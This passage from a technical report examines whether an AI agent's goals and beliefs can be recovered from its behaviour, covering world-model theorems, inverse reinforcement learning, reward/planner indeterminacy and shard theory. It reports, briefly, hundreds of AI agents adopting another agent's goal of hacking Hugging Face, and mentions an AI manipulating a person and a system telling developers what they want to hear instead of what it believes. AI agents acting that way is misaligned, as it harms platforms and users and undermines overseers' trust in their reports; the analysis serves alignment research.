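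Goals can change in deployed systems. Levine recounts that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. An observer who combined their choices from before and after this change, assuming one fixed utility, would make the same mistake as the observer who pooled weekdays and weekends.

Nayebi comes closest to proving that competent agents need something like lasting drives. His memory theorem implies that an agent with low regret must track any hidden change in conditions that reverses the best bet. Nayebi compares the variables that do this to emotions, because they persist and influence behaviour across many tasks. But such a variable is nearly the opposite of a stable objective, because it must change whenever the conditions that determine the best bet change.

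Everitt and Richens, who proved the 2024 theorem, also co-wrote a paper with a negative result about objectives, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses an AI system that answers questions about the weather, including some that its developers cannot check directly. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the developers would judge correct. If the developers make no mistakes during training, both strategies get a perfect score.

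Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest version. They call an agent robustly capable if it is optimal under every distribution shift. Richens and Everitt derived a causal model from this property, but it does not determine which of the two objectives the system has, because either version can satisfy it.

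## Recovering beliefs and goals together

The methods described so far start from either a known goal or a known environment. Someone evaluating a trained system may know neither its goal nor its beliefs, and an error about one can then offset an error about the other.

In the guessing game, the agent guesses whether a hidden variable Y is 1 or 0, and an intervention sets Y to 0 with probability q. Both kinds of mistake have cost the same so far. Suppose instead that guessing 0 when Y is 1 costs c₁ points, and guessing 1 when Y is 0 costs c₀. Guessing 1 is then the better choice whenever the probability that Y is 1 exceeds the *threshold*

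t = c₀/(c₀ + c₁).

If both mistakes lose the same number of points, the agent should guess 1 when the probability of 1 is above 0.5. If missing a 1 loses three points and missing a 0 loses two, the threshold is 0.4, so the agent should guess 1 even when 0 is somewhat more likely.

Let b be the agent's own probability that Y is 1 when nobody interferes. The intervention lowers this to b(1 − q), so the agent switches from 1 to 0 at

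q = 1 − t/b.

An agent with a belief of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5 switches at q = 0.375, and so does an agent with a belief of 0.64 and a threshold of 0.4. We can therefore recover only the ratio of threshold to belief, t/b, from the switch. Here the ratio is 0.625, and any belief fits if the threshold is 0.625 times as large. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents, because they make the same guess at every value of q.

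If Y is really 1 in 80% of cases, the second agent has a false belief. By its own scoring, it should keep guessing 1 until q reaches 0.5. An observer who wrongly assumed that the scoring penalized both kinds of wrong guess equally would conclude that the agent had an accurate model.

### A lottery with known odds

A second experiment can separate the belief from the threshold. The derivation is original to this report.

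The observer now replaces whatever process normally determines Y with a lottery that sets Y to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. The agent knows p. How often Y would otherwise be 1 no longer matters, so the agent switches exactly when p equals its threshold t. The observer can then use the first experiment to calculate the agent's belief, b = t/(1 − q).

| Belief that Y = 1 | Threshold | Switch when Y is set to 0 | Switch in the lottery |
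|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.4 | q = 0.375 | p = 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | q = 0.375 | p = 0.5 |
| 0.96 | 0.6 | q = 0.375 | p = 0.6 |

The estimate of the belief is less precise when the observer doesn't know the score. When the observer knew it, a regret of up to 0.1 in the original game left an estimate between 0.73 and 0.89. Without it, the same regret can move both switching points, so the estimate can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.98.

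Richens and Everitt's theorem already requires the agent to do well under lotteries like this one, since they are mixtures of interventions that fix Y. If the agent has only two actions, the observer therefore doesn't need to know the utility function in advance. From lotteries between fully specified situations, the observer can learn, up to a common scale, how much more utility the agent gets from one action than the other in each situation. The formula for recovering probabilities needs only these differences. But the observer must still assume that the agent maximises the same utility function in all the experiments.

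The agent also has to believe the description of the lottery. Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5 suspects that, half the time, nobody carries out the draw and Y stays as it was. It would switch at p = 0.2, where it thinks the overall probability that Y = 1 is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. An observer who trusted the first experiment would wrongly infer a threshold of 0.2 and a belief of 0.2/0.625 = 0.32. The method also assumes that the agent chooses optimally given its beliefs and costs, since an irrational planner could switch at almost any probability.

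Even if all this holds, the lottery reveals only the part of the utility function that affects the choice. A bonus of 100 points whenever Y was 1 would not change the agent's guesses, just as the rainy-day bonus would not change the behavior of an agent that cannot affect the rain.

### Savage's theorem and state-dependent utility

A classic result in decision theory applies to agents whose beliefs and values are both unknown. Savage's framework, as *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) describes it, has a set of possible states of the world and a set of acts, each assigning a consequence to every state. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain postulates, they determine a unique probability for each set of states and a utility for each consequence that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

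The probabilities are unique only if each consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a ticket that pays £100 in a drought and one that pays £100 in a wet year. If a pound is worth the same to her in both, she must think a drought has a probability of 50%. But if a pound is worth three times as much to her in a drought, because her crops have failed, her indifference implies a probability of only 25%.

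The same adjustment works for any preferences of this kind. We can multiply the utilities in each state by some positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. This multiplies every act's expected utility by the same factor, so the ranking of acts stays the same.

Savage's postulates exclude some forms of state-dependence but not this one. As *Context-dependent Utilities* explains, one postulate requires an agent's preference between two constant acts (acts that each give the same consequence in every state) to be the same whichever event has occurred. The farmer satisfies this postulate because she prefers more money to less whatever the weather. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane analysed this problem of state-dependent utility in 1990.

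In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms under which an agent maximises expected utility with utilities that depend on events. Under these axioms, the agent's preferences do not determine unique probabilities, so Karni and Schmeidler offer an economic reason for selecting one probability distribution as the agent's beliefs.

An observer in Savage's framework can vary the farmer's tickets but not the weather. Suppose somebody could cause a drought with a known probability p, and the farmer was indifferent between the two tickets at p = 0.25. She was also indifferent between them under natural conditions, so she must think a natural drought has a 25% probability. The observer also learns that she values money three times as much in a drought.

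This works only if an artificial drought would affect her the same way as a natural one. If she expected compensation for an artificial drought, money would be worth less to her then than in a natural one, and the comparison would fail. The same condition applies to the guessing game, where mistakes must be as bad in the lottery as they are when nobody interferes. The observer can allow values to depend on the state, but has to assume that they do not depend on how the state came about.

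### Predicting choices in a new environment

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has seen it act. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate the limits of such predictions. They represent the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and hidden background factors. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under this model.

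The observer has data on the agent's decisions and their results in one environment. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *grounded* in that environment if its model correctly predicts the results of every available decision there. They consider groundedness a reasonable assumption if, for example, the agent learned by reinforcement in the same environment.

Many models can make the same predictions about one environment but different predictions about what would happen after an intervention. An agent is *weakly predictable* under a shift if at least one decision would be suboptimal under every model that fits the data, so the observer can be sure the agent will not take it. It is *strongly predictable* if the same single decision is best under all these models. Weak predictability is sometimes enough for safety, since the decision the observer can rule out may be the dangerous one.

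Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The result Y is 1 if the patient is healthy afterwards and 0 otherwise. It depends on both the treatment and the patient's blood pressure Z, which has two levels. The AI is grounded in a population where 40% of patients have Z = 1. Doctors then consider using it for people who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Which treatment will the AI prefer for them?

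In the data, treatment 1 works for all of the 40% who had Z = 1 anyway, and treatment 0 works for half of them. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what either treatment does when Z is forced to 1, so the AI might believe that each treatment's success rate in this group is anywhere from 0% to 100%.

| | Known successes, as a share of all patients | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
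| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 40% | 100% |

In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI expects it to work for 40% of patients and treatment 0 for 80%, a difference of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, the AI expects it to work for 20% and treatment 1 for 100%, a difference of −0.8. Either treatment could be the worse one, so the observer can't rule out either.

Both extremes can occur. In the environment that Bellot and colleagues construct, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients after the intervention and treatment 0 for 20%. They also give a second model that fits the training data exactly but predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. Two AIs with the same goal, one using each model, would make the same choices in training but opposite choices for the new patients.

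Their Theorem 1 generalises this comparison. For a result that is either 0 or 1, and an agent that sees nothing before it decides, the observer can exclude decision d* after an intervention that sets Z to z if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d*(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z).

The left side is the lowest possible success rate for d, and the right side is the highest possible for d*. The full theorem also covers results between 0 and 1 and agents that see some variables first.

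Predictions are easier when the intervention produces a situation that was already common in training. In the medical example, suppose a share f of patients have Z = 1, and treatment 0 still works for half of them while the other treatment works for all of them. The observer can then exclude treatment 0 if f > 0.5f + 1 − f, that is, if more than two thirds of patients already have Z = 1.

Using an agent grounded in several environments also narrows the range, as Bellot and colleagues show in a second theorem. Richens and Everitt's theorem is the limiting case, because the behaviour of an agent that performs optimally under every local intervention determines the model. But if the agent knows that something about Z has changed but not how, its behaviour in the original environment doesn't narrow the range at all, and either treatment could be worse than the other by the maximum possible difference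 of 1.

Less accurate beliefs make the agent harder to predict. If its probabilities can differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of 0.1, the two worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

An unknown goal has a similar effect. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, Y*, instead of Y, and the observer knows only that the two are related. Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever Y indicates health, Y* does too with probability at least 0.9. The lower bounds then become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about the relationship, both fall to −1. They need no assumption about how Y and Y* are related after the shift, because the bounds already allow for every possibility. The observer can therefore tolerate a proxy goal in principle, but has to know how closely it tracked the intended goal in training.

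Behaviour reveals even less about whether the agent considers its decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues ask how much better or worse the agent thinks a person's outcome would have been had that person belonged to a different group. If the average outcome for the person's actual group is 0.7, the agent may believe the difference is anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always includes zero and has a width of one, so no amount of observation can show that an agent intends to be unfair or that it is close to fair.

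Beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to constrain. Before the second drug, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI might believe that choosing treatment 1 harms nobody, or that up to 40% of patients stay ill under treatment 1 but would have recovered under treatment 0.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards jointly

Some researchers nevertheless try to estimate beliefs and rewards from the same data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares how economists and computer scientists approach this, and points out that a policy contains fewer numbers than the beliefs and rewards behind it. For the robot that can stay or move between an office and a corridor, the policy consists of two probabilities, one for moving out of each place. An observer who knew nothing else would have to infer nine numbers from them: four rewards, four beliefs about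 where each action leads, and a discount factor.

The review also gives a reward that fits any behaviour perfectly. Both fields often assume that the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value, a rule called *softmax*. The observer can then set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If the robot leaves the office 90% of the time, leaving gets a reward of log 0.9 = −0.11 and staying gets log 0.1 = −2.30. Every state then has a total value of zero, counting the small bonus for unpredictability that softmax implies. Where an action leads therefore makes no difference to its value, so the rewards fit the robot's behaviour whatever it believes about its environment.

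Excluding solutions like this requires extra assumptions. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This reduces the problem to inverse reinforcement learning in a known environment, whose ambiguities remain. Some newer, model-free methods work directly from observed transitions without estimating the agent's beliefs. According to the review, they still implicitly assume rational expectations.

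Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, present algorithms that infer an agent's preferences when the observer does not know how the environment works. The algorithms did well against methods that had this information. The term "unknown environment" can be misleading here because it refers only to the observer's knowledge. The algorithms assume that the agent's policy is nearly optimal in the real environment, so they do not estimate any false beliefs the agent may have.

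If we know the reward, we can infer beliefs instead. The review describes *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), which studies where professional players aim their serves. We can reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, we can then infer from the player's serves how they think each direction affects their chance of winning. Like the world-model theorems, this method starts from the goal and infers the model, but it allows the model to be wrong.

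A weaker assumption is that the observer knows the reward for just one action in each state. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on, and measured the value of continuing against that. If the observer also knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor, one such *anchor* per state is enough to recover the other rewards. A wrong anchor gives wrong rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the environment changes.

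In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate an expert's reward and beliefs together. They assume that the expert chooses actions by softmax given its own model of the environment, which may be wrong. They note that without a further restriction, one cannot distinguish a high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. For example, a robot that keeps pushing a sticky door may value getting through very highly, or it may overestimate how often the door opens.

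Wei and colleagues therefore add a prior distribution that favours accurate beliefs, with a parameter λ for how accurate they expect the expert to be. Suppose the data contain ten pushes, of which seven opened the door. With λ = 1, the prior makes a belief of 0.7 about 4.6 times as probable as a belief of 0.9. The ratio falls to 1.2 with λ = 0.1 and rises to nearly five million with λ = 10. How well the method separates beliefs from rewards therefore depends heavily on the choice of λ. Wei and colleagues say that the prior reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent".

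They mainly aimed to train systems that perform well, and their algorithms outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot control tasks. When λ is large, the estimated model matches the recorded transitions closely but is pessimistic about actions outside the data, which discourages the trained system from trying them. This is useful for control, but the estimated beliefs about unfamiliar situations may come from the algorithm's caution rather than from the expert's beliefs. Those are the beliefs an observer would most need to predict the expert's behaviour after a shift.

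Cognitive scientists use similar models to study how people infer each other's thoughts. In the *Bayesian theory of mind*, an observer treats another person as a planner who sees only part of the world and may act on false beliefs. Another approach assumes that paying attention takes effort, and estimates how much along with the reward. Both can explain mistakes that a model assuming accurate beliefs cannot, but the observer must specify how the person forms beliefs and chooses actions.

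Field experiments can test such assumptions. The review cites structural models that researchers estimated on a control group and that accurately predicted a treatment group's behavior. This is good evidence that a model can predict the effects of the change tested, but another change might depend on beliefs or values that the experiment did not affect.

The assumption that people choose well given their beliefs is harder to check. Anderson and colleagues attribute the tennis players' suboptimal serves to distorted beliefs, but a player with accurate beliefs and a poor strategy might serve in the same way. According to the review, there is relatively little work on how to tell irrational beliefs from an inability to optimise.

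## When the planner is unknown too

So far, the observer has assumed that the agent chooses well given its beliefs, or has at least known what kinds of mistake it makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat a policy π as the output of a *planner* p applied to a reward R:

π = p(R).

The planner p accounts for all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy if p turns the reward R into that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and what the agent would do in every state, so watching it for longer would add nothing. The observer still has to work out which compatible pair describes the agent.

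They are interested in machines that infer what people want, but their argument applies to anything with a policy, including a robust AI agent.

### Three pairs for one policy

In the guessing game, Y is 1 with probability 0.8, a right guess scores 1, and a wrong guess scores 0. A player who always guesses 1 could be any of the following.

| Planner | Expected reward for guessing 1 | Expected reward for guessing 0 | Guess |
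|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Takes the lowest | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Guesses 1 whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first player is trying to be right and is good at it. The second has the opposite goal and is as bad as possible at achieving it. The third has no preference and follows a rule.

Any other numbers in the last row would fit equally well. This is the whole proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which states that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy. Behaviour therefore gives no information about the reward unless we assume something about the planner.

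This would be a serious problem for anyone trying to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose a helper must choose between two outcomes, each worth between −1 and 1 to the agent. Picking either one could leave the agent 2 points worse off than picking the other. Tossing a coin loses at most 1 point on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

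### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They argue in three steps that preferring the simplest theory doesn't help.

1. Any compatible pair yields a program for the policy. Take the program that outputs the pair and add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
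2. A program for the policy yields *degenerate* pairs with a few extra lines. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward. Another gives a reward of 1 for whichever action the policy takes and 0 for all others, and has a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third is the second with both signs reversed.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant c more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

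If the simplest pair took a million bits and these conversions added at most 200, no degenerate pair would take more than 1,000,200.

If a pair (p, R) is compatible, so is its reverse (−p, −R), where the planner −p treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Reversing the signs adds at most c to the complexity, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the complexities of a pair and its reverse differ by at most c.

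Both results require a programming language in which none of these conversions adds more than c to the complexity of any pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language *c-reasonable* and count two pairs as comparably simple if their complexities differ by at most c. Some condition like this is necessary, because one could design a language that encodes the true pair as "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long encoding. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The proofs also assume deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, though that state can include the agent's whole history.

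Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, though they have only qualitative arguments for this. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of every bias, which can vary from one good to another. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. The pair would also have to specify which tendencies count as biases. People from different cultures disagree about that, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements.

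The first argument is weak, since a full description of someone's policy also has to reproduce the effects of every bias. The shortest program for the policy might itself work by planning for a reward, in which case the reasonable pair could be the simplest and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer copies of it. The second argument is better, because no tendency in a policy is labeled as a mistake.

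Even if the conjecture is false, how strongly simplicity supports the reasonable pair depends on the description language. Suppose that pair is ten bits shorter than its rivals in one language. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so it would favour the reasonable pair by about a thousand to one. In another language, a degenerate pair might have the same advantage. More evidence usually makes the choice of language matter less, because rival theories make different predictions. But compatible pairs predict the same behaviour in every state, so evidence from behaviour can never correct a bad choice of language.

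Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time need not penalise the second degenerate pair. Its planner normally runs the policy once for each available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner with access to the reward's source code can recognise this construction and run the policy only once. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours the pair with zero reward, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the other two. A rule that the planner and the reward must be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest could still satisfy it.

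### More shifts do not help

An agent that minimises −U makes the same choices as one that maximises U after every intervention and every mixture of interventions, because in any environment the expected value of −U is the negative of the expected value of U. In the guessing game, if somebody sets Y to 0 with probability q, the maximiser and the minimiser both switch guesses at q = 0.375, and so does a player who follows the rule "guess 1 while q is below 0.375".

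Amin and Singh's method of designing environments therefore fails if the planner is unknown. In the gamble example, values of 3 for A, 10 for B and 0 for a failed gamble fitted the agent's switch at 0.3. An observer who assumed the agent minimises value would find that −3, −10 and 0 fit equally well, in this and every other environment.

Whether an objective is stable becomes ambiguous too. We could equally say that the agent that valued A at 3 points on weekdays and 6 at weekends always values it at 3, but has a planner that mistakenly doubles that value at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case, in which an AI system manipulates a person into acting differently. The person may now be rationally pursuing a new reward, or may have the old reward and a planner that no longer serves it. Unless we limit how much the planner can vary between contexts, we could therefore say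 of any agent that its objective stays the same across them.

An observer can still recover a world model when the utility function is given. Richens and Everitt's method uses the utility function, the agent's choices and a bound on its regret. Regret depends on the choices and their results, so the bound can hold whatever planner produced the choices. Once all three players in the table respond to q in the same way, an observer can infer from each player's choices that Y is 1 with probability 0.8.

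In this game, the observer doesn't need to know whether the agent is trying to score well or badly, since a player who tries to guess wrongly also switches at 0.375. But a theorem about goals has no independent standard of competence, because judging whether an agent is competent requires an objective.

The planner matters again only if the observer wants the agent's own, possibly false, model of the world, as with the office robot.

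### Assumptions about rationality

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* about rewards or planners, which one could not derive from observation. They suggest that researchers look for a minimal set of these to build into their methods.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested what such assumptions contribute in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated agents moving through 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead, or tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a noisy version that chose its moves by softmax. The observer saw full policies in 8,000 grids and had to infer the rewards.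 All the methods below represented the planner with the same kind of neural network. Each method's score is the true reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

| What the observer assumes or knows | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent chooses by softmax | 79.7% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 of the grids | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to optimal (used as a starting point) | 86.4% |
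| Only that the agent plans the same way in every grid | 2.6% |

In the last two rows, the observer learned the planner and the rewards together. The only difference was whether the network started out imitating an optimal agent. Without that start, it recovered almost nothing about the agents' rewards but predicted their actions better. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started by imitating an optimal agent. An observer can therefore predict behaviour fairly well, even after a shift, while being badly wrong about the goal.

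Assuming near-optimality excludes the reversed pairs but not the other two degenerate pairs, because the policy is optimal under both of their rewards. Shah and colleagues' experiment attached rewards only to squares, which excluded the pair that rewards the policy's own actions.

Assumptions about the planner can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact model of optimal planning. For the optimal agent, the exact model scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. For a noisy version of the same agent, the exact model scored only 8.7%, while the learned planner scored 91.4%. Skalse and Abate think that no model of human behaviour, whether built by hand or by machine learning, will realistically be free of such errors.

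### Learning from known rewards

An observer who knows the reward in some tasks can learn how the agent's actions relate to it and apply that to other tasks. The observer in the third row of the table avoided the impossibility result this way. Shah and colleagues' findings were mixed, because learning the planner helped less than representing it with an imprecise network hurt.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this loss by not modelling the planner. It trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that the network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method achieved close to the maximum score for every type of agent.

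They also tested the method on simulated robot arms, with 1,280 training tasks. In one experiment, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations showed it only reaching towards the target without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained to imitate the demonstrations made no progress.

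In simpler reaching tasks, some demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the target. The method still inferred rewards that led to near-optimal policies, because a consistent error can be undone. Reaching for the mirror image is a physical version of the reversed planner, and the known rewards were enough to identify it.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the observed behaviour, weighted by their probability. This requires a flexible enough network, successful training, and new behaviour drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. If half of the training agents were maximisers of U and half were minimisers of −U, all labelled with those rewards, the average would be zero, and the method would infer that none of them had a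 goal. It relies on the labels for information that behaviour lacks, so if the sign of every label were reversed, it would learn the reversed goals just as easily.

For a trained AI system, the labels are hard to get. Developers know which reward they used in training, but labelling the system's behaviour with that reward assumes that the system adopted it as its goal, which is often what they want to find out. They could instead use labels from systems whose goals they are more confident about, but only if the new system's goals lead to behaviour in the same way. That condition could easily fail for a more capable system or after a distribution shift.

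### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the agent's algorithm might reveal what its behaviour does not. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could have would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently.

Alice might want to win the money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are below 50%.

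This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A program might have a variable called "probability of winning", but a brain or a neural network has no such labels. An investigator first has to work out what each internal state represents, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the old problem of *symbol grounding*. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they look for an encoded goal.

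### Indeterminacy or labelling

Suppose an investigator can find and edit the scores that a player in the guessing game stores for right and wrong guesses. If the investigator swaps the two scores, a maximiser of U and a minimiser of −U both start trying to guess wrongly. A player that follows a fixed rule does not change its behaviour, because its choices do not depend on stored scores. A player with a separate reward for each action would change only the responses whose entries the investigator edited.

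The difference between planning and following a rule is therefore real. Behaviour doesn't reveal which one an agent is doing, but an experiment on its internals might. The difference between maximising U and minimising −U looks more like a choice of notation. Control engineers often write an objective as a cost function to be minimised, and nobody thinks this changes the controller.

Some cases of rule-following are also partly a matter of notation. The shortest program for a complicated policy may calculate the expected U of each action and choose the action with the highest value. Someone could call that program a planner that ignores its reward, and set the reward to zero, but the planner would still contain the ranking of outcomes.

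The choice of sign does not matter to an evaluator who only wants to predict what an agent will do after a shift, but it does matter when someone gives the inferred reward to a different planner. An assistant that maximised −U for a person who wanted U would bring about the worst outcomes it could. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, since deciding which of someone's tendencies to serve and which to correct is partly a value judgement.

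The division between goals and mistakes also has practical consequences. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and then loses sleep and misses the deadline anyway. A better forecast would make her start sooner if she had underestimated the work, but it would change nothing if she enjoys writing through the night. Similarly, an AI system that performs badly by its developers' standards may be planning poorly for the goal they intended or planning well for a different one. Better planning would fix the first problem, but in the second case it would make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

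## Building a competent agent without a single objective

One way to test whether robust competence requires a single objective is to try to build a robust agent without one. The simplest candidate is a *heuristic bundle*, a set of rules that each respond to particular situations and share no objective. Somebody could attribute an objective to any agent, including this one, so the test is whether the bundle can perform well without storing an objective and without behaving as if a single scale of value covered all its situations.

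### Rules for particular situations

The dominant view in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998). *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divided the control system by behaviour instead. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander, and the one above sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Each layer consists of small processors that send each other messages along fixed wires. The processors share no memory, and none controls the others within its layer.

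The avoidance layer of Brooks's robot treats every point the sonar detects as the source of a repelling force that weakens with the square of the distance. It combines these forces with a pull towards the current heading and drives the robot in the resulting direction. A higher layer can replace signals inside a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running. If the higher layer produces nothing in time, the robot still behaves sensibly at a lower level of competence. The robot wandered around laboratories and computer rooms that nobody had simplified for it.

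Brooks expected such robots to have several conflicting goals whose importance depends on context. A robot inspecting railway sleepers, for instance, should get off the track when it hears a train. In his design, layers can pursue different goals at the same time. The wiring determines which signals reach the motors by giving some layers priority over others, but it contains no measure of how much each goal is worth.

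*Intelligence without Representation*, a history of this research, quotes a 1991 paper in which Brooks rejects explicit representations of goals inside the machine but allows partial models of the world. The world-model theorems are compatible with this position because they take the goal as given.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes human judgement in a similar way, as an *adaptive toolbox* of simple rules, each suited to a certain kind of problem. A fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of her gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. She can guess which of two cities is larger by considering one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and going by the first one that distinguishes them. Each rule specifies what to look for, when to stop looking and how to choose. Both rules can work well in the right setting,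 but neither helps her compare the value of a catch with that of a correct guess.

Bundles of rules are hard to extend. Gat describes an apparent "capability ceiling" for robots with Brooks's architecture and criticises its weak modularity. A higher layer works by interfering with signals inside a lower one, so changing the lower layer can break the higher one.

### Values that share a world model

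Shard theory describes a more flexible agent. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), drawing on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. The reference page *Shard Theory* defines a shard as a computation in a brain or artificial network that steers behaviour when certain contexts activate it. If the behaviour earns a reward, learning strengthens the circuits responsible, making the shard more likely to activate on similar inputs.

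In one of Pope and Turner's examples, a person has a shard for juice. When it is active, the person is more likely to choose plans that their world model predicts will lead to juice, and may be less likely to choose plans that won't. Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe the process that combines their influences into a plan as a kind of bidding.

A *contextual value* is a preference that influences decisions only in the contexts that activate it. Unlike a reflex, it uses the world model to choose plans by their predicted outcomes. Suppose the office robot has a reflex that makes it turn left at the photocopier when its battery is low, because the charger has always been there. If somebody moves the charger, the robot will go to the wrong place until its rule changes. A robot with a contextual value for charging would instead look for a plan that its model predicts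 will end at the charger, so it would find its way to the new location once it learned where that was.

The advantage increases with the number of values. If the robot also has a value that litter activates, both values can use the same model. Learning that a door has jammed will then change the robot's routes to both the charger and the litter. A robot with only reflexes would need a separate correction for every rule that sends it through that door.

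The world-model theorems give some reason to expect a shared model. The storage argument against large lookup tables also favours one, because without it the agent would have to repeat the same facts in many rules. But Richens and Everitt's converse result shows that a single accurate model is enough to plan for any utility function. An agent could therefore plan well for one value on Monday and an unrelated one on Tuesday.

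### Two contexts and one choice

Suppose the office robot works in two contexts. In the first, there is litter on the floor, and picking it up scores two points more than ignoring it. In the second, a window is open, and shutting it scores six points more than leaving it open. The robot has one rule for each context, and each rule picks the better action. Its regret is zero in both, although no part of the robot encodes either score difference. The same rules would be optimal if picking up the litter scored 600 points more than ignoring it and shutting the window scored only a tenth of a point more than leaving it open.

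More generally, let U_c(a) be the score for action a in context c. We can replace it with

k_c × U_c(a) + b_c,

where b_c is any number and k_c is any positive number, without changing which action is best in that context. Each context can have its own k_c and b_c. Gambles within a context would reveal how the outcomes there compare with one another, but they would leave the ratio of k₁ to k₂ open. Even perfect choices in every context therefore give no information about how much an improvement in one is worth compared with an improvement in another.

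Now the robot finds litter and an open window at closing time, and can deal with only one. Suppose each rule has a strength and the robot follows the stronger one. If the strengths are 5 for litter and 2 for the window, the robot picks up the litter. It gains two points when it could have gained six, so its regret is four. The earlier tests could not have revealed this, because the robot would have passed them with any positive strengths.

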